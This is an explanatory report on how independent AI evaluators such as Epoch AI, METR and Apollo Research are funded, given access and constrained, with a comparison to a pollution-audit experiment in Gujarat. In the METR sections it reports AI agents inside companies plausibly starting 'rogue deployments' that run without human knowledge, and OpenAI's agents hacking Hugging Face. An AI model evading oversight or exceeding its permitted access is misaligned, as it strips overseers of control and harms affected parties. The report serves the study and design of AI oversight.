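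Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that contributors who had hoped to give the public early warning of dangerous AI had instead helped an AI company build it. One reader accepted OpenAI's funding and access to the solutions but objected that Epoch had concealed them.

### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. It had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

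The held-out set was supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Besiroglu first described it as a set OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then said in a fuller statement that the set would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This protects less than what Besiroglu had described, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

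Epoch and OpenAI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, saying that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". The difference is important because a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

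Outsiders could not verify either assurance. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he told The Decoder that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce, but one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and added that people often train on test data without noticing.

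A held-out set does allow an indirect check. If a model has learned the answers that its developer can see, it should do better on those problems than on held-out problems of similar difficulty. Epoch later made a harder set called Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures needed for this comparison. Of the 48 problems Epoch used for testing, OpenAI had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, and five of the eight were held out:

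share solved of the problems OpenAI had = 3/28 ≈ 11 per cent

share solved of the held-out problems = 5/20 = 25 per cent

This is the opposite of the result expected if GPT-5 Pro had memorized answers. However, eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage. The check also cannot show whether OpenAI used the benchmark to guide its research, because doing so would tend to raise scores on both groups of problems.

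Testing can expose held-out questions to the model's developer. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro partly through OpenAI's web application, so the questions passed through OpenAI's computers, though the solutions did not. When Epoch tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it used another firm's computers for data security. An evaluator can do this only if the developer lets others run its model.

### Two scores for o3

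Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 per cent of the FrontierMath problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25 per cent.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. It may have let the model use more computing power on each problem. And it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. An earlier statement by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, supports the second explanation. According to Candid.Technology, he said that o3 scored above 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

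The model had also changed, since OpenAI's December result came from a prerelease version of o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found that the public o3 did significantly worse than the December preview.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch kept all 180 in the larger set, the December system would still have scored 45/290, or about 15.5 per cent, even if it had failed all 110 added problems. The rest of the gap would then have to come from the model, the scaffold or the computing power.

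These problems could arise without misconduct. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that o3 had seen some of the answers, but a model that had memorized most of them would surely have solved more than a quarter of the problems. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports that the critic Gary Marcus used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of o3. The evidence supports the milder complaint that OpenAI compared an expensive run of its own model with rivals' scores of around 2 per cent, while outsiders did not know how much extra help o3 had received.

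Scores that a company reports for its rivals can also be unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 87.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test, cut this to 78 per cent within three hours and had raised it to 83 per cent by the next day.

Epoch's April result also counts in its favour, because the score it published for its sponsor's model was less than half what the sponsor had claimed.

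### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It did so for Tier 4. On the 2025 web page inviting mathematicians to a meeting to finish the problems, it disclosed that OpenAI was paying and would have access to everything except a held-out set.

Thirty mathematicians attended the meeting in Berkeley, California. Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Choosing problems this way may have put OpenAI at a slight disadvantage, because it removed problems that an OpenAI model could solve but kept some that other companies' models might have solved.

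The held-out set also improved. Epoch had planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of the first 300 problems (about 17 per cent). For Tier 4, it withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems (about 42 per cent).

Epoch has also taken money from another AI company, on terms that better protected its independence. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model and supplied free computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on Tier 4. Technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong answers, so the score may slightly understate the model's ability.

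Companies don't need to see the problems to have their models tested. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into Google's system and collected the answers themselves, while Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. OpenAI, however, still had 28 of those problems.

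### Tier 4 in late 2026

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 90.2 per cent, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer usefully separate the best models.

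Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own. Such shortcuts are possible because FrontierMath grades only the final answer. When Tier 4 was new, models had solved just three of its problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

These scores come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In late 2025 Epoch AI knew of errors in 2 per cent of the problems and cautiously assumed a rate of 10 per cent. But in June 2026 it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 per cent, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so Astra's score of 97.6 per cent corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones.

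量子位 reports that OpenAI noticed more errors in FrontierMath than expected during its own testing, before Epoch's audit. Giving a tested company access can therefore improve a benchmark. It can also be unfair, because a competitor that can't see a problem can't show that its model's "wrong" answer was right.

### What it would have cost to do better

Epoch took OpenAI's money for FrontierMath, kept quiet about it, and gave OpenAI access that its competitors lacked. These three faults did different kinds of harm, and some would have been much easier to avoid than others, though critics often treat them as one.

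Epoch's decision to take OpenAI's money was defensible. One LessWrong reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and without OpenAI, Epoch would have needed another funder. It had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, so refusing might have led to a smaller benchmark, a later one or none. Epoch could also test everyone's models with the problems, and it did not hide a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

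Secrecy was the least excusable fault because it would have been so easy to avoid. The contract allowed Epoch to tell every contributor that an AI company was paying. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part or asked for more money, which is a reason to tell them. Naming OpenAI required its permission, and Besiroglu thought Epoch should have bargained harder for it. If OpenAI had still refused, Epoch could have held back the benchmark until OpenAI agreed. OpenAI gave permission by 20 December, so the delay would have been about six weeks.

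Unequal access would have been the hardest issue to avoid, because OpenAI probably valued being able to test its models on the problems whenever it liked. If Epoch had kept all the solutions and run every test itself, OpenAI might have paid less, or nothing. Sharing the problems with every company would have been fairer but made leaks more likely. Private testing on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, raised a similar issue of unequal access.

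Epoch could also compare companies using only the held-out problems. This would cost little money but make the scores less precise. If a model has probability *p* of solving each of *n* problems, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error of the score is about 7 percentage points on all 48 Tier 4 problems and 11 points on the 20 held-out ones. A real difference of 10 points between two models could easily go unnoticed. A larger held-out set would reduce the error, but OpenAI would then have access to fewer of the problems it paid for.

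Epoch's newer benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties by using problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers to leak. A grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported one of them, the *FrontierMath* collection of open problems. Epoch charges for the programs that check solutions, but promises to offer them to all buyers on the same terms and never exclusively to one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems and the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other four solved none, so problems this hard reveal little about how those four differ.

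Another way to treat companies equally is to use new problems each time. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems and 24 hours each, all within four days. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The project published the problems, solutions and full records of the runs. Because the problems become public, each round needs ten new ones and another group of expert graders.

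## METR and Apollo Research: two ways to fund and contract outside evaluators

Epoch AI took money from OpenAI and xAI on very different terms. Two other outside evaluators have general rules about taking money from the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced models, refuses their money and relies on donations. Apollo Research asks the companies it assesses to pay.

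### Donations or fees

As of November 2026, METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It also cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Under an earlier, less strict rule that METR's Beth Barnes described on a forum, METR was open to donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

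METR chose independent funding so that it could pursue the research it thinks most promising and to help keep that research accurate. But this makes it dependent on donors, which Barnes said limited METR's hiring when AI companies were offering very high pay. Money seems to be less of a problem now. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donations can evidently support one large evaluator, but donors would probably not pay for routine tests of every new model from every company.

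Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for charging fees. Apollo wants evaluation to become an industry like other established ones, where evaluators are paid fairly. Until a better mechanism exists, it generally asks the company it evaluates for a fee at market value. It does not accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

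A fee makes the company bear the cost of testing its own product, which seems fair. Apollo's ban on other grants is also sensible, because a company could otherwise pay an ordinary fee for a report and reward a favorable one later with a large grant. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the company if it hopes for another contract. PPD, the CRO in the Ketek trial, had the same commercial reason to keep its client happy. Apollo's published rules set no limit on how much of its income may come from one client, though Apollo has published only part of its policy.

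METR's rule has a gap too, because METR accepts free use of the companies' models, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process and companies charge for). The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and thinks METR's are worth millions of dollars. Free tokens for testing a company's own model are not much of a gift, since testing a model requires running it. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for those.

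Donors can have interests of their own. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and from there to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR but admits having no proof. Even if that is true, the tie is much weaker than a fee from Anthropic would be, because Anthropic can't cut off the money when it dislikes a report.

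### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an unusually frank account of the deal behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study, which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after those decisions.

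The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied. The report concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

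However, any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, until it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading a damning private report, the public would have seen the same list of four participants. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have kept any such departure secret.

Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it concedes was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without any mention.

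METR admits that it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies. Partly for the same reason, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

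A careful evaluator would anyway drop a claim it could not defend. The lack of comparisons between companies is a greater loss, because a company has a strong reason to improve its monitoring if everyone can see that a competitor's is better.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In May 2026 METR published an unfavourable review of one section, on the risk that models would automate AI research, because it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. After Anthropic responded, METR updated the review to reflect changes it expected the company to make. It published both versions and explained how they differed.

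The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was also critical. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

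The three reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful outsider with only the public version would have been too optimistic and could not have noticed. METR could tell the public which way the missing evidence pointed, but readers still cannot judge the examples themselves.

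Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. This reflects well on Anthropic, but a company's veto right makes such reviews harder to trust, because the public would probably never hear of one the company had blocked.

The terms changed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they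 publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published two assessments in November after seeing extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

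| METR's work | What METR could see | What a company could block | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Any of its non-public information, but not the report itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
| October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The whole review, or any part of it | METR reported that there were none |
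| November assessments of Anthropic | A private risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

METR had the weakest rights in October, yet that review appeared without redactions. In November it had better rights and far more access, but readers could not see most of the best evidence. These outcomes are consistent because a company will want to remove more from a review when the evaluator has seen more of its secrets. Greater access can therefore improve an evaluator's judgement while making it harder to check.

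METR's right to disclose redactions partly makes up for this. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so a reader who has only METR's conclusion is relying on a difficult judgement.

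### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator needs people inside the company who will answer its questions. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of access, which critics thought was too little. METR published a detailed report in late August.

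About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was its technical contact for METR.

On 9 October, after what it described as a thorough investigation, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what each person had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers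 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers had published a four-page letter the day before. They denied leaking concerns to The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said OpenAI had told him in person, and never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

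Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

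Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that it accused them of mishandling information, or that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's job. The two sides disagree about whether anyone broke the rules and why OpenAI acted. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR, so the claim that it did so in private depends on Korbak's account. The three may also have been dismissed for different reasons, since Wang's explanation does not involve METR.

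What they allegedly shared is still unclear. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An evaluator might have good reason to ask about this, even though a company would have good reason to protect it.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not end the work immediately. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is only slightly reassuring, because they may have finished the testing before the dismissals.

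It is harder to tell whether other employees now say less to evaluators. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, people who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to say little. This could reduce an evaluator's access without any change to its contract.

The law gives such employees little protection. Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law that covers disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

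Companies can deal with much of this by contract. They could agree with the evaluator on a written list of what staff may share, and name someone to settle doubtful cases quickly. Toronto's hospitals did something similar when they began to list whom a researcher could warn about a drug. A list would also protect the company, because an employee who shared more than it allowed could not claim to have misunderstood.

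### Whether access can replace money

Suppose that publishing a particular claim would raise the chance of a company ending its relationship with an evaluator by *p*. If the relationship is worth *F* to the evaluator in fees and *A* in access, the expected cost of publishing is

*p*(*F* + *A*).

METR's rule against company money reduces *F* to zero, apart from the free tokens, but does not change *A*. If *A* is worth $5 million, *F* is $1 million and *p* is 10 per cent, refusing the fee reduces the expected cost from $600,000 to $500,000. These numbers are invented, and evaluators are unlikely to make this calculation, but the example shows why refusing a fee may change little if the evaluator mainly wants access.

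An evaluator in this position is likely to publish its most important findings and leave out some minor ones. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report fits this well. METR published its central conclusion, but it left out some minor unflattering claims and accepted redactions that it might have fought, even though no company had paid it a fee. So dependence on access can have some of the same effects as dependence on money, although the only direct evidence is METR's own admission, and the concessions it describes are fairly small.

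METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that *p* can be low. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May and received much better access in October. By then Anthropic had publicly committed itself to outside evaluation, so dropping METR over a harsh review would have looked bad. A company without such a commitment could decline to invite METR. Outsiders might not find out, because METR warns staff in its confidentiality policy that even confirming a lack of access to something reveals information.

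A clear advantage of refusing fees is that the evaluator loses no income if a company ends its access. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, so the six at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of its staff. If Anthropic sent them away, METR would lose a valuable project but could still pay their salaries. An evaluator that depends on fees might have to lay off staff unless it had plenty of other clients.

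An evaluator that does charge could get some of the same security from a multi-year contract with a fee fixed in advance. The right to publish matters at least as much. Apollo promises in its published norms to refuse work that would misrepresent its research, but it does not say there whether a client can block a report's publication. METR has disclosed whether the client had that power for each of its recent assessments, and Apollo could easily do the same.

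### Whether voluntary evaluation gives false comfort

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because the two are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

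Gyges also objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. A bank cannot expel its supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR is also tiny compared with Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. If the public believes that such an arrangement amounts to regulation, it may stop asking for actual regulation.

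A reader of METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report made a similar point: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This may become less true as companies face pressure to show that outsiders have examined their work. Companies that signed the White House accord in September, for example, pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. But a company can usually choose a different evaluator, while METR has no substitute for Anthropic's internal data.

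The critics are right that METR can't make Anthropic delay a model, hand over a document or keep the arrangement going. They are less persuasive when they suggest that its work is therefore worthless. METR told the public that the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports was inadequate, and that the company's monitoring looked weaker from the inside. A company looking for false comfort would not have wanted those findings. False comfort is a greater danger when a company advertises that evaluators are present before anyone has read their findings.

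METR makes only modest claims for its work. It wrote that the pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. Nine days after Gyges's article, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gave a fuller answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

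Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could then check its reasoning. This partly answers the complaint about friendships, because a biased evaluator would find it harder to hide a weak investigation. Cotra also thinks publication is the main way AI companies learn from one another about safety, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at these companies read their rivals' reports for practical ideas, but often find too little detail to use.

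METR's November assessment shows how far off this is. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence because it might help competitors move faster, though some of the same details might also have helped those competitors work more safely. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions. But if they remove the evidence that matters most, readers must again trust the evaluator, so METR's ties to the companies matter.

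EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help when an evaluator is too close to a company, because a second evaluator with no friends there could run them and compare the results.

### Privacy for the evaluator

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that knew what was in a test could tune its model to pass. Running the test on the company's own computers can expose the questions, as it did with FrontierMath.

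Both evaluators restrict who can see their work. Apollo starts each new project at its strictest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to relax it has to justify doing so. METR makes a secret copy of its testing software for each evaluation of an unreleased model, and only the people working on that evaluation can use it. METR staff refer to the model by a code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is.

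These measures mostly stop leaks to the outside world or between projects. They do less to keep a test secret from the company that runs the model. To do that, an evaluator needs either the company's promise not to read or keep records of the evaluator's sessions, or a copy of the model on computers the company doesn't control. Companies are likely to resist handing over copies of their most valuable models, because somebody might steal them.

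METR's embedded team at Anthropic uses equipment and workspace that Anthropic supplies. A company can normally inspect its own computers, so Anthropic might be able to see what the team is testing and which criticisms it is drafting. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic has a good reason to keep its secrets on its own machines, but the team could write its notes and drafts on METR's computers if it left out the most sensitive details.

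If an evaluator keeps a test private, outsiders can't find its faults. METR eventually publishes much of its methodology and many of its tasks. It described the methods behind its report on the Hugging Face incident but withheld its prompts and code. An evaluator could also ask another evaluator to check its current tests for errors, without revealing them to the company.

Confidentiality can also keep a warning from getting out. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They may mention specific published results, but should avoid sweeping statements about how one company compares with the others, except in official communications. This is a reasonable rule for people who know several competitors' secrets. But a METR employee who thought one company was much more careless than the rest could not say so without METR's agreement, much as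 Cisneros needed permission to speak to the FDA about Ketek. METR could reduce this risk by stating in its policy which officials its staff may always approach about a serious danger.

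## Who should choose and pay the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the White House accord

METR refuses money from the companies it assesses and Apollo Research charges them, but neither can examine a company without an invitation. An outside body could choose the evaluator and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such an arrangement on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and found that it made auditors much more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, the companies still hire their own auditors.

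### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

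The court foresaw conflicts of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed suitable degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed inaccurate reports. These rules achieved little. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality.

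Audits were so cheap that many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that stayed under the old system during the study paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers, working with the regulator, randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

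- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever they reported.
- Staff of engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings.

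To set the fee in the second year, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

*d* = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged *d* over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor who matched the checkers exactly would score zero, and one who reported too little pollution would have a negative score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so rewarding accuracy added nothing to the total paid in fees.

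### False reports and real emissions

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

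The checkers' readings did not gather just below the limit as the auditors' did. If the auditors' pattern had arisen because plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, or because officials set the limit to suit the plants, the checkers would have found it too. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the checkers found, even though a very low reading would have pleased the client. Apparently, it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to take a measurement.

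Across all pollutants, the checkers found 56 per cent of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent. So about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant obeying the law. Under the new system this share was 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, lower. Auditors in the new system still reported some false readings, putting 39 per cent of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, compared with 14 per cent in the checkers' readings.

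Plants also polluted modestly less under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10 per cent of the plants.

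### Which part of the new system worked

The experiment shows only the effect of the new system as a whole, because every plant in that system received the same set of changes. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show how well random assignment would have worked without repeat checks, or how well a central pool would have worked without either. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later. Duflo and colleagues found evidence that it improved reporting further, but they did not randomize it separately, and auditors may have improved in the second year for other reasons.

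The parts probably depend on one another. If auditors receive a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the fee and also take a payment from the plant. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose them, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Assigning auditors does little good if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

The higher fee alone is unlikely to have made auditors honest. It was 21,000 rupees more than the average price under the old system, but the researchers estimated that travelling to the plants and taking the measurements cost about 26,000. An auditor who had been inventing numbers would therefore have made less money, on average, after starting to measure, even with the higher fee.

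Reporting improved under the new system even when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. They could do this because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The improvement therefore didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest people. An auditor's good character was evidently a poor guide to what it would report for a client that had chosen and paid it. This matters for AI because the public mostly has to rely on evaluators' reputations.

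The experiment did not test what happens when the audited plants have to fund the central pool, because the researchers raised the money for it. It also lasted only two years, and with more time plants and auditors might have found ways around the checks.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Under the accord, a company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people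 and make sure that somebody fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The words "auditor or evaluator" cover two different jobs. An auditor might read a company's records to see whether staff followed its procedures, while an evaluator might run the model to see whether it can get past the controls. A company could arguably satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting firm that never tests a model. A company with good controls on paper but a dangerous model would be more comfortable with that choice.

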